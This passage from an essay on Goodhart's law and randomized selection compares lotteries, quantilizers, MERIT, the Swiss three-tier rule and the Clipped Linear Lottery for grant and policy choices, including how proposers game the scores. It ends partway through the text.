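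The dip can also come in the middle of the range. Liu and Tsay asked 680 management researchers and 943 psychologists to choose repeatedly between pairs of papers, most of them highly cited. In management, votes rose with citations, fell for papers with roughly 250 to 400 citations, and then rose again for the most cited. In psychology, votes were flat in the middle. Their simulation produces the same middle dip when feedback is strong but equally strong for every paper. Under those conditions, early luck can carry a mediocre paper quite far, but only a good paper reaches the top.

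The survey is weak evidence. It covered only 64 papers in each field, and the respondents were a convenience sample who may have voted for names they recognized. If the pattern is real, though, it reverses the case for a simple lottery, because the top-ranked option would be the best choice and a draw from the top share would include options from the dip. Liu and Tsay therefore recommend a three-tier lottery, in which journals accept papers that all reviewers favour, reject papers that all reviewers oppose, and choose at random among the rest.

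### When bad proposals have the largest errors

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that if errors are independent of true value, selecting for a high score is never worse, in expectation, than picking at random. At worst, when the errors are very heavy-tailed, the top-ranked proposal is only average in expectation. The highest score can mark the *worst* choice only if bad proposals are especially likely to have large errors in their favour.

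Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct such a case. True value is never below zero, and the lower it is, the larger the error tends to be. As the bar rises, the expected true value of proposals that clear it falls to zero, the lowest possible value. For high bars, it shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the bar and b is larger when the error has a lighter tail. Doubling the bar therefore cuts expected true value to a quarter when b is 3, and to a sixteenth when b is 5. Lighter tails make expected true value fall faster, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case, so an institution can't judge its risk from the tail alone.

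*On Goodhart's law* has a more extreme example, in which worse options have errors with heavier tails. Expected true value then falls without limit as selection tightens. This is worrying because the score would pass the usual checks. Its errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

The same paper simulates a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The score underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 possible settings, the score and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting had 56,539. This is a toy model of a familiar mistake, in which a forecast gets one feature of people's behaviour wrong and the option that depends most on that error wins.

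A critical review published beneath *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that this kind of dependence is normal, because proxies tend to fail in unfamiliar conditions, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. In the reviewer's example, smiling faces indicate happy people in ordinary life but would indicate nothing in a world full of lifelike dummies. The objection seems right for public policy. A traffic forecast calibrated on ordinary roads will probably be least accurate for the most unusual scheme, which is also more likely to do serious damage.

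### Three ways a draw can still fail

Even when true value falls near the top, an institution can draw from the wrong pool.

The cutoff may be so low that the draw mostly picks mediocre proposals, as when the city widened it from the top twenty to the top fifty.

The bar may also be so high that only bad proposals are eligible. Suppose the city's other harmful proposal ranks second, with a forecast of 18. A draw from the top two then has an average forecast of 19 and an expected true value of −31. The lottery doesn't help, because both proposals are harmful. Setting the bar relative to the best score, for example by admitting everything within 20% of it, helps keep mediocre proposals out but makes this failure more likely. When errors are heavy-tailed, the best score is often far above all the others, so the top proposal may be the only one in the pool.

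Finally, high scores may be possible only for harmful proposals. Suppose the city's top twenty proposals all have high forecasts only because they postpone repairs, and each will do 30 units of harm. A draw from the top ten gives an average of 15 − 30 = −15, a draw from the top twenty gives 12 − 30 = −18, and a draw from all 100 gives 5 − 6 = −1. No selection share solves this problem, so the city needs a forecast that accounts for repairs.

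### How an institution could find out

The easiest test is to score the same proposals again with a separate panel or a different forecasting model. If the same proposal comes first, its original score was at least not an accident of one panel or model. If a different proposal leads each time, much of each score is noise, and large jumps in the scores suggest that the noise has heavy tails.

Independent scores also improve the selection. In the heavy-tailed example above, a single panel with a bar of 5 admits 7% of candidates, of whom 55% are skilled. Three independent panels, each with a bar of 1, also admit 7%, but 89% of those are skilled, the same share a single panel would get with bell-curve errors. The institution has to combine the scores in the right way, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that aggregating several metrics could make a score more robust by reducing its variance.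 But if errors follow a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the average of ten scores is no more accurate than one score, because a single extreme error dominates the average. Taking the median or requiring every panel to approve does help.

Rescoring can't detect an error that all the panels share. The institution has to compare its old forecasts with what happened to find such errors. It can then examine the tail of the errors with a standard tool, the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithms of the ratios of the largest errors to a cutoff. If the errors follow a power law, this average settles at a steady value as the cutoff changes. A value of 0.5, for instance, means that errors twice as large are four times as rare.

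Kwa and colleagues applied this estimator, along with other checks, to two models that score the output of language models. Scores for 16,000 machine-written texts looked light-tailed. One model's scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to interpret. They had no true values, so they examined the scores and argued that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors. A public institution can't safely make that inference. A panel that rates proposals from 1 to 6 can't produce heavy-tailed scores, yet a proposal rated 6 can cause an enormous loss. *On Goodhart's law* describes a possible case in which the score has no long tail but true value has one on the negative side, so the error has a long tail too.

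Past results can also correct the scores. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how to use the results of many experiments to improve the estimate for each one. In the bell-curve example, this kind of correction would lower the city's top forecast from 20 to 12.5 and leave the ranking unchanged. If the records show that some types of proposal have much larger errors than others, the correction can change the ranking, and the city may no longer need a draw.

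The most direct test is to compare the outcomes of past choices by rank, as the Billboard analysis did, and see whether they get worse near the top. This takes many cases. Even if top-ranked proposals turned out harmful half the time, and those ranked second to tenth only one time in ten, the city would need about twenty outcomes from each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. If it adopts the top-ranked proposal every year, it will need twenty years to collect the first group and will never collect any of the second. Several cities could pool their records if they score proposals in the same way.

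## Whether randomizing is rational, and how to shape the draw

An institution that knew how likely each of its scores was to be wrong, and by how much, would not need a lottery to get the best expected result. Goldberg and colleagues prove this for a funder with a full probability model, which lets it calculate from the reviews how likely each proposal is to have any given true quality.

Given the reviews, every possible selection of proposals has an expected value. A lottery picks one of these selections at random, so its expected value is a weighted average of theirs and can't exceed the highest. The funder can therefore do at least as well without a lottery by choosing the selection with the highest expected value.

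Suppose the city's ten best proposals have forecasts of 20, 18, 16, 15, 15, 14, 13, 13, 13 and 13, and the city knows that exactly two of them will do 50 units of harm each. If it suspects all ten equally, each has an expected harm of 10, so the top-ranked proposal is worth 10 and a draw from the ten is worth 5. If its analysts instead think there is a 60% chance that the top-ranked proposal is harmful, and suspect the other nine equally, the top-ranked proposal is worth 20 − 30 = −10 and the second about 18 − 8 = 10. The draw is still worth 5. Either way, the city should subtract the expected harm from each forecast and adopt the proposal that then ranks first.

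This result shows that uncertainty alone is not a reason to draw lots, though there may be other reasons, such as fairness or shorter panel meetings.

### The worst-case reply

The proof assumes that the city can say how likely each proposal is to be harmful. If it has no trustworthy basis for those probabilities, it can compare rules by the worst expected result each could have. Suppose it must adopt one of two proposals, A and B, each with a forecast of 20. One of them will do 50 units of harm, and nobody knows which.

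| Rule | Expected value if A is harmful | Expected value if B is harmful | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt A | −30 | 20 | −30 |
| Adopt B | 20 | −30 | −30 |
| Toss a coin | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Tossing a coin raises the worst expected result from −30 to −5. A city confident of even odds would also expect −5 from adopting A, so it would gain nothing from the coin. The coin helps only a city that doesn't trust its estimate of the odds enough to act on it.

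Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, for situations where the chooser can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. Goldberg and colleagues argue that funders are often in this position. Statistical models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice, and funders rarely have data on proposals' true quality to check a model against.

They describe the funder's problem as a game. The funder commits to a chance of selection for each proposal. An opponent who knows these chances, but not the result of the draw, then chooses the true ranking that is worst for the funder. Randomizing helps because the opponent has to choose before the draw. A real funder faces no such opponent, but a proposal's defects also exist before the draw.

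The k/q limit on a quantilizer's expected harm also holds for the worst case, meaning the worst pattern of harm with a given average. It doesn't conflict with the theorem about probability models, because that theorem applies when a city knows how likely each proposal is to be harmful, while the limit applies when it knows only the average harm. Most real institutions probably have some beliefs about which proposals are harmful but trust them only partly, and neither result shows how much weight to give those beliefs.

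A city that applied worst-case reasoning at every step would never stop tossing the coin. Once the coin had picked A, adopting A could still give −30, while another toss could do no worse than −5 in expectation. The city therefore has to commit beforehand to accepting the first result.

### Diversifying when nobody knows what works

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski makes a related case for giving different people different treatments when nobody knows which is best. He imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone in a community and kills anyone who goes untreated. Researchers know that one of two treatments works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, the whole community lives or the whole community dies. If it gives each treatment to half the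 people, exactly half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

To choose the proportions in less extreme cases, Manski uses *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In one of the paper's examples, a school district knows that students complete 2.7 years of high school on average under its present curriculum, but the average under a new program could be anything from 0 to 4. Let d be the fraction of students who get the new program. If the program turns out as well as possible, the district loses 1.3 years for each student it left out, so the average regret per student is 1.3(1 − d). If it turns out as badly as possible, the regret is 2.7d. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at d = 1.3/4 = 0.325, where both are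 about 0.88 years. The largest possible regret would be 1.3 years if every student stayed on the old curriculum and 2.7 if every student moved to the new one.

Splitting the students also works as an experiment. In Manski's example, 90% of the students in the new program complete their first year of high school, so the district learns that the program's average is between 0.9 and 3.9 years. Under the same rule, this range puts 40% of students in the new program. As more results arrive, the share rises to 50%, then 70%, and finally 100%.

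Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, explains that other standards lead to different choices. A planner who assigns probabilities and maximizes expected welfare gives everyone the treatment with the higher expected value. *Maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, keeps every student on the old curriculum, because the new program could give 0 years. Only minimax regret always splits the population when the better treatment is unknown.

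A planner who does assign probabilities may still split the population between two treatments because they are risk-averse, as an investor buys both stocks and bonds. This is consistent with the theorem against lotteries, because a half-and-half split is one of the available options, and a planner who especially wants to avoid losing everyone may value it more than either treatment alone.

### A single policy for everyone

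In the x-pox case, the agency can be certain of saving half the community by giving each half a different treatment. If it instead tossed one coin and gave everyone the treatment it picked, the expected survival rate would still be 50%, but everyone would live or everyone would die. An agency that dreads losing everyone therefore has a good reason to split the population rather than toss a coin. A city that must adopt one binding policy for everyone can't hedge in this way.

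Manski recognizes that diversification requires many separate cases. A doctor with one patient has to choose a single treatment. Governments could apply different carbon rules to different firms, but all the emissions would affect the same climate. Manski (2013), in *Randomizing Regulatory Approval for Diversification and Deterrence*, applies minimax regret to a regulator that faces many similar applications and knows only that their average social value lies between a negative number A and a positive number B. The regulator should approve a fraction B/(B − A) of them. If the average could be anything from −10 to 30, it should approve 75%. The derivation assumes an infinitely large group, so that approving each application with a 75% chance means approving 75% of them. With one application, the regulator can only approve or reject it.

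For a single policy, a lottery can lower the chance of disaster but not its severity. In the running example, drawing from the top ten reduces the chance of a harmful choice from 100% to 20%. This is valuable if the city has reason to distrust its top-ranked proposal but can't say how much. It is not enough for a city that can't survive even one harmful choice.

The choice of worst-case standard also matters. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who chooses between a new policy and the status quo, using data that might not reveal which is better even in unlimited quantity. Under maximin, the policymaker keeps the status quo regardless of the data. If all the city's proposals could do harm, maximin would likewise rule out all of them. The quantilizer avoids this result because the city also knows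 the average harm, which guarantees an expected value of +5 for the draw from the top ten, compared with 0 for doing nothing. A city that can't vouch for the average has no such guarantee. But doing nothing also has a drawback, as Manski points out in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, because a society that always defers to the status quo may never learn which innovations work.

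Minimax regret gives more support to lotteries but doesn't single out one rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when the uncertainty is large enough, infinitely many rules tie for best by this standard, all of them randomize for at least some data, and they can recommend different policies for the same data. Because policies are often hard to randomize in practice, the researchers identify which of these rules randomizes least often. In their main example, a country decides whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tested. If the countries could differ widely, this rule randomizes only when the estimated range of effects includes both gains and losses, and not always then. So even under a standard that favors lotteries, an institution with clear evidence should choose without one.

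### Alternatives without a lottery

An institution that distrusts its highest scores could mark down the uncertain ones, exclude the proposals at the very top, or choose one from the middle of the eligible pool.

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, mark down uncertain scores by ordering proposals by *expected rank*. Their statistical model estimates each proposal's quality from the panel members' scores, allowing for members who are unusually strict or generous. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is at least as good.

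Suppose proposal X has a slightly higher estimated quality than Y, but its estimate is much less certain. Y has a 45% chance of being at least as good as X, and each of ten weaker proposals has a 20% chance of being at least as good as X, so X's expected rank is 1 + 0.45 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.45. X has a 55% chance of being at least as good as Y, but each of the ten weaker proposals has only a 1% chance, so Y's expected rank is 1 + 0.55 + 10 × 0.01 = 1.65, which puts it ahead of X. In 500 simulated panels, each with ten members and 50 proposals, ranking by expected rank estimated the true ranks with an average squared error of 3.7, compared with 4.3 for simple averages.

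Goldberg and colleagues compared corrected scores with lotteries, using simulated reviews in which some reviewers were stricter than others. Funding the top third by corrected score did about as well as either lottery they tested, and using uncorrected averages instead did much worse. In this test, the benefit came from correcting the scores, not from the draw. But the simulated errors were of the kind the correction assumes, and no such correction can reveal a harm that every reviewer has missed.

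The next table compares rules that don't need a corrected score. The middle columns show the expected value for two possible positions of the harmful proposals. The last column shows what the city can guarantee if it knows only that the 100 proposals contain 100 units of harm in total.

| Rule | Harmful proposals ranked 1 and 10 | Harmful proposals ranked 1 and 5 | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
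| Adopt the top-ranked proposal | −30 | −30 | −80 |
| Draw from ranks 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Draw from ranks 2–10 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| Adopt the fifth-ranked proposal | 15 | −35 | −85 |

Excluding the top-ranked proposal improves the result here because that proposal is harmful. But it also lowers the guarantee, because the remaining nine have a lower average forecast and each has a one-in-nine chance of being drawn instead of one in ten. The city should exclude the top-ranked proposal only if it has evidence that this proposal is especially suspect, such as past results that get worse at the very top of the ranking.

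If the city doesn't know where the harm lies, taking the fifth-ranked proposal protects it no better than taking the first. With a good model of the errors, though, choosing a fixed rank can beat the draw. In Denrell, Liu and Le Mens's model of skill and luck, a candidate who performs at about 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled when luck is heavy-tailed and a 75% chance when it follows a bell curve. For a candidate drawn at random from the best 40%, the chances are 67% and 73% respectively. But the draw also limits harm, and that limit holds even if neither version of the model is right.

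### The Swiss rule

The Swiss National Science Foundation's three-tier lottery estimates each proposal's quality by its expected rank, so the funding line is also an expected rank. The statistical model gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks, and proposals whose range includes the line enter the draw.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to five panels' scores for applications to a February 2020 fellowship call. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method selected five for funding, rejected five and drew two from the remaining four. The panel for science, technology, engineering and mathematics also had four proposals in its draw for two places. The humanities, social science and biology panels needed no draw because the ranges left a clear gap at the funding line.

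Although agreement among members was only poor to fair on all five panels, three panels needed no lottery because the ranges were narrow. Heyard and colleagues used 50% intervals, which, under the model, miss the true rank half the time. They call this a "political choice", made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. Wider intervals would put more proposals into the draw.

The theorem about probability models applies to this rule because the foundation has such a model. For any goal it specifies, the foundation could do at least as well by choosing the best selection under the model as by drawing lots. Heyard and colleagues also defend the draw on practical grounds, because it avoids long and possibly biased discussions of proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart.

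Sharp boundaries between the tiers can produce odd results. When Goldberg and colleagues reproduced the procedure with Swiss data from 2020, they found proposals whose chance of funding fell from 75% to 52% when the number of grants rose from 89 to 90. They also constructed an example with ten proposals and three places in which the top three are guaranteed selection, but a tiny change to one proposal leads to an equal draw among all ten.

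### MERIT

Goldberg and colleagues' design, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), is based on the worst-case argument. It needs an interval for each proposal's quality but no probabilities within the interval. One proposal is better than another if its interval lies entirely above the other's, but if the intervals overlap, either could be better. Any ranking that fits these comparisons could be the true one.

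MERIT gives each proposal a chance of selection, and the chances add up to k, the number of places to fill. For any possible ranking, the chances of the k best proposals add up to the expected number of them that the funder selects. MERIT sets the chances so that the lowest value of this number across all possible rankings is as high as possible.

Suppose there are four proposals. The first's interval overlaps only the second's, while the intervals of the second, third and fourth all overlap one another. With one place, either the first or the second could be the best, so MERIT gives each a chance of one half. With two places, the first must be among the best two, and any of the others could join it. MERIT therefore selects the first for certain and gives each of the others a chance of one third. The funder then selects at least 1⅓ of the true top two in expectation, whereas always taking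 the first and second guarantees only one. But the second proposal's chance falls from one half to one third even though the funder has more money. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule can always achieve the best worst case and also avoid this kind of drop.

For a large competition, the computation has five steps:

1. Reject any proposal that lies entirely below at least k others.
2. Accept any proposal that lies entirely above at least n − k others, where n is the number of proposals.
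3. Find the best chances for the rest, starting with a few possible rankings and adding any that would give a worse result until none remain.
4. Move probability from clearly weaker proposals to clearly stronger ones, so that a weaker proposal never wins while a clearly stronger one loses.
5. Hold the draw, which needs only one random number.

On a 2019 laptop, this took less than five minutes for more than 11,000 papers.

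Goldberg and colleagues tested the Swiss rule and MERIT on reviews from the Swiss foundation and from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025. On some of the data, the share of the true top group that MERIT could guarantee was up to 0.19 higher than under the Swiss rule. MERIT maximizes that share, so its advantage is unsurprising. An institution worried about its top scores would learn more from the share of proposals that each rule accepted without a draw.

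| Reviews and source of the intervals | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss grants, statistical model | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| Swiss grants, full range for every missing score | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| NeurIPS talks, leaving out one reviewer at a time | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| ICLR papers, leaving out one reviewer at a time | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| ICLR papers, bell-curve error model | 21.2% | 9.5% |

On the Swiss data, the source of the intervals mattered far more than the rule. With the statistical intervals, about 99 of the 353 proposals (28%) were certain of funding, and only 13 entered a draw, for seven places. Fewer than 9% of the possible scores were missing, but allowing each missing score to take any value on the scale cut the share accepted outright to 5.4%. Even then, each proposal in the Swiss draw had a 92% chance of success.

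MERIT's worst case also differs from the one the city worries about. MERIT counts how many of the truly best proposals the funder selects, so choosing a disastrous proposal lowers the count no more than choosing one that narrowly missed the top group. And it considers only rankings that fit the intervals, so it gives no protection against a harm that lies outside a proposal's interval because no reviewer thought of it.

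### The Clipped Linear Lottery

Lotteries with sharp boundaries bring back some of the arbitrariness they are supposed to remove. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) illustrates this with eight candidates for two awards. A three-tier lottery gives one award to the best candidate and draws between the next two for the other. One extra point from one reviewer lifts the fourth-best candidate into the draw. That candidate's chance rises from zero to one third, and the chances of the other two fall from one half to one third each.

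The *Clipped Linear Lottery* makes a candidate's chance of selection rise gradually with its score. The funder averages each candidate's reviews on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the averages by a slope, and adds the same number to all of them. Results below 0 become 0, results above 1 become 1, and the final values are the candidates' chances. The funder chooses the added number so that the chances sum to the number of places, then holds the draw.

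In the paper's example, there are four candidates for two places, the slope is 2 and the added number is −0.6. The chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The two middle candidates must therefore have average scores of 0.4 and 0.7, since 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8. The lowest score is at most 0.3 and the highest at least 0.8. If the score of 0.4 rises to 0.45, the added number has to fall to −0.65 to keep the total at two, and the middle chances become 0.25 and 0.75. (This assumes that the highest score is far enough above 0.8 to stay at a chance of 1.)

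Goldberg and colleagues call a lottery L-smooth if changing one review by d changes everyone's chances by at most L × d in total. With r reviews per candidate, a slope of Lr/2 guarantees this. The one half is there because any chance one candidate gains has to come from the others.

Smoothness costs some quality, because weaker candidates sometimes win. For k places and n candidates, the lottery's total expected score falls short of the top k's total by at most

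k(1 − k/n)/(2Lr)

With ten places, 100 candidates, five reviews each and L = 1, this is 0.9, or 0.09 per place on the 0-to-1 scale. The paper proves that no other rule with the same smoothness can guarantee a shortfall below 0.81 in this case.

Goldberg and colleagues tested how unstable the existing designs are by changing single reviews by one point in three sets of real reviews. They searched for the change that most shifted candidates' chances of selection in total. With 10% of candidates selected, that change moved one candidate's chance by the following amounts.

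| Reviews | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Swiss grants 2020 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

One point from one reviewer could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under either design on all three datasets. With 50% selected, the largest shifts were between 0.43 and 0.57. These are the worst cases in thousands of reviews, and most one-point changes would have a smaller effect. Simply choosing the top-ranked proposals can be worse, since one point near the funding line can move a chance from 0 to 1, but the shift of 0.92 on the Swiss data is almost as large. For the same loss in quality, the Clipped Linear Lottery was much smoother than both designs.

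### Proposals that never enter the draw

Unlike a quantilizer, the Swiss rule and MERIT put no limit on any one proposal's chance of winning. Both automatically select a proposal whose interval lies far enough above the others, no matter how much hidden harm it might cause.

Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, whether any candidate can be certain of selection depends on the slope. At a slope of 0.5, any two candidates' chances differ by at most 0.5, so nobody can be certain of selection if fewer than half of the candidates are selected. At steeper slopes, the highest scorers can be certain of selection.

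Even when no proposal is certain to win, a sloping lottery favors the scores that a quantilizer is meant to guard against. Suppose the city uses one to fill its single place, and each extra unit of forecast adds five percentage points to a proposal's chance. With the ten forecasts listed earlier, the top-ranked proposal has a 35% chance and the fifth has a 10% chance. If these two are the harmful ones, the chosen proposal has an average forecast of 17.6 and an expected harm of 22.5, for an expected value of −4.9. A uniform draw from the same ten has an expected value of +5.

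An institution could cap every proposal's chance of winning, but this would conflict with MERIT's rule that a clearly weaker proposal never wins while a clearly stronger one loses. Whenever the highest scorer lost, every proposal with a clearly lower interval would have to lose too. MERIT's rule makes sense if the intervals contain the proposals' true values. If they might all miss the same kind of harm, the institution needs to be able to pass over the highest scorer.

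A lottery offers more protection when a smaller share of proposals can succeed. The Swiss competition had 353 proposals and could fund about 106. Each would have a 30% chance in a draw from all of them, so automatic funding makes a proposal at most 3.3 times as likely to win. To cap every chance at 50%, the foundation would have to include at least 212 proposals, or 60% of the total, in the draw. It would give up a lot for a small gain in protection. For a city that adopts one proposal out of 100, automatic selection multiplies the winner's chance by 100, and a cap of 10% requires a draw among only ten.

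## How proposers and forecasters respond to a draw

The calculations so far take the proposals and their scores as given. In practice, sponsors choose what to submit and how hard to work on it, forecasters choose what to report, and both will adjust once they know how the institution selects proposals.

### Competing for rank

*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey in which faculty at top US universities spent 19% of their available research time on grant proposals. It uses the economic theory of contests to estimate how much of a grant program's benefit is lost to the time spent on proposals.

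In their model, each researcher has an idea with some scientific value. The funder can't see that value, so it funds the strongest proposals. A strong proposal takes work, though less for a good idea than for a poor one, and each researcher puts in whatever effort maximizes their expected payoff. Writing may sharpen the idea a little, but otherwise the effort improves the proposal's rank without improving the research, so it counts as waste in the model.

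Suppose first that the panel ranks proposals perfectly. Competition then raises how strong a proposal must be to win funding, until the weakest funded researcher spends the whole value of the grant on getting it. If that researcher's idea is worth w, the paper's illustrative cost formula implies that a researcher with a better idea, worth v, wastes w²/v. When money is plentiful, w is low and researchers with good ideas waste little on their proposals. When money is scarce, w approaches the value of the best idea, and preparing proposals uses up nearly all the value of the funded ideas.

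The next table applies this to the paper's illustrative pool, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rare.

| Rule | Average value per grant | Average waste per grant | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Fund the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Fund the top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Draw one in three of the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

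The second and fourth rules fund the same number of projects, but the draw's net gain is more than 50% higher. A one-in-three chance of a grant is worth a third as much as a certain grant, so each entrant does a third of the work they would do for a certain grant. There are three entrants for each grant, so the waste per grant is the same as if the funder had paid for all of the top 45%. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the efficiency of such a draw depends only on the share of proposals that clear the bar, not on how many win.

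The draw also funds weaker projects, with an average value of 0.66 instead of 0.81. It does better overall only because the effort it saves is worth more than the quality it loses.

The draw's advantage grows if researchers also want grants for prestige or promotion, since they then work harder on proposals without producing more science. If these private rewards are worth 0.25 per grant, funding the top 15% produces a net loss of 0.04, which is worse than awarding no grants, while the draw still produces a net gain of 0.09.

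Real panels make mistakes, which slightly improve efficiency in this model because leading applicants have less reason to perfect a proposal when the panel can't reliably tell it from the next one. Gross and Bergstrom find that competitions still become inefficient as awards become scarce, provided that panels don't systematically prefer weaker proposals.

They knew of no study that directly compared the waste under the two systems, but they described two episodes that fit the model. In 2014, Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on their applications than before. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a two-stage process in 2012, partly to reduce applicants' work, but the total amount of work barely changed. If the prize determines how much effort applicants make, shorter forms won't save much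 work, but a draw could, because it reduces what each applicant can expect to win.

A draw should also reduce exaggeration in the highest scores, a benefit that the model leaves out and that matters to an institution worried about hidden harm. Some of the effort that goes into a proposal makes its weaknesses harder to see. If the top-ranked proposal always wins, a sponsor in second place can gain the whole prize by slightly inflating its forecast. In a draw from the top ten, a sponsor safely above the cutoff gains nothing by doing so.

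### Effort at the bar

Sponsors still have an incentive to exaggerate under a draw, but it is concentrated at the bar for entering the draw, where a proposal's chance of adoption jumps from zero to one in ten. If adoption is worth $1 million to a sponsor, clearing the bar is worth $100,000.

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*, in which people learn how an institution will judge them and change whatever it measures. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, Braverman and Garg (2020) study a judge who publishes the chance of acceptance at each score. Applicants can then pay to raise their scores without changing their real qualifications, and they do so if the higher chance of acceptance is worth more than the cost.

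In one of their examples, scores run from 1 to 100, everyone at 50 or above is qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the judge sets the bar at 50, people with scores of 48 and 49 will raise their scores to reach it. A bar of 52 keeps them out, because going from 49 to 52 would cost as much as acceptance is worth. But then people at 50 and 51 have to raise their scores too, even though they are already qualified.

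Sometimes no cutoff score separates qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Suppose that half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, the other half are qualified and score 2, and the burden of moving from 1 to 2 is half the value of acceptance. If the judge accepts only those who score 2, everyone will score 2, and half the decisions will be wrong. If the judge also accepts a random half of those who score 1, the better chance of acceptance no longer outweighs the burden of moving up, so nobody moves and 75% of the decisions are right.

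Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this. Under simple assumptions about costs, if the judge also counts the effort that qualified people waste, at least one optimal rule gives nobody a reason to alter their score. Under such a rule, the chance of acceptance never rises faster than the cost of gaining points. This is another argument for a sloping lottery such as the Clipped Linear Lottery. If each extra unit of forecast raises a proposal's chance by five percentage points, a sponsor gains nothing by exaggerating if inflating the forecast by one unit costs at least 5% of what adoption is worth to them.

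The same result implies that as AI tools make exaggeration easier, the slope has to become flatter and the best achievable outcome gets worse. When exaggeration takes no effort, every proposal must have the same chance, so the city gains nothing from making forecasts.

Such a rule is also hard to keep. Once applicants have submitted honest scores because they expect a lottery, the judge can make better decisions by ignoring the lottery and accepting everyone above the original bar. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomized rule more accurate than the best fixed bar has this problem. Applicants who expect the judge to do this will exaggerate. The city therefore needs a binding commitment, such as an ordinance that requires the draw. Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to give the judge noisier information from the start, because the judge can't undo that later. For example,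 a panel that sees only short summaries can't reward fine differences between long proposals.

### Filling the pool

Sponsors can also change how many proposals the city receives. Suppose the sponsor of the top-ranked proposal, which has a forecast of 20 and does 50 units of harm, submits nine lightly rewritten copies. With a fixed bar of 12, the number of eligible proposals rises from ten to 19. The sponsor's chance of winning rises from 10% to 53%, and the expected value of the draw falls from +5 to about −12.

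A fixed share is even easier to exploit. The best tenth of 109 proposals holds 10.9 places, and the sponsor's ten versions fill nearly all of them, so one of the ten wins 92% of the time. Sponsors of mediocre proposals can also exploit a fixed share by submitting hopeless proposals, which increase how many qualify until their own gets in.

In a draw, proposers can improve their chances by submitting more proposals, even exact copies. If the top-ranked proposal is chosen instead, ten exact copies are no better than one. Ten different versions do help if the forecasts are noisy, because the most favorable of ten normally distributed errors is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

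Sponsors can also use an AI tool and a rough copy of the city's forecasting model to revise a plan until its forecast is high enough to make it eligible. The easiest revisions may be the ones that hide harm. If all ten eligible proposals end up with 50 units of harm each, the draw yields 15 − 50 = −35. Choosing the top-ranked proposal would yield 20 − 50 = −30, so the lottery is now slightly worse.

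The k/q limit is still correct, but k has changed. Ten proposals with 50 units of harm each raise k, the average harm over 100 proposals, from 1 to 5, so the limit for a draw from the top ten rises from 10 to 50. A city that estimated k from records made before sponsors had these tools would still think its limit was 10.

Manski shows that random approval can discourage harmful applications, but this benefit is also weaker when applying is cheap. People apply only if their chance of approval, multiplied by what approval is worth to them, exceeds the cost of applying. Suppose a regulator faces 100 possible applicants. Twenty have projects worth 30 to society and 50 to the applicant. The other 80 have projects that cost society 10 but are worth 10 to the applicant. The regulator can't tell the two kinds apart, and an application costs 2.

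If the regulator approves a random 20% of applications, the 80 harmful applicants stay away, because a 20% chance of gaining 10 is worth no more than the application cost of 2. The other 20 apply and four win approval, for a social gain of 4 × 30 − 20 × 2 = 80. Approving everyone would lose 400.

If the cost of applying falls to 0.2 and the approval rate stays at 20%, all 100 apply, and the regulator approves 4 good projects and 16 harmful ones on average, for a loss of 60. To keep the harmful applicants away, it would have to approve only 2% of applications, which would reduce the gain from 80 to 8. In Manski's model, the best random approval rate and the gain from it are both proportional to the cost of applying.

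This deterrent also works only if sponsors of good projects have more to gain than sponsors of bad ones. If a contractor profits most from the scheme that puts off repairs, a low chance of approval will drive away the honest sponsors first.

### Protecting the pool

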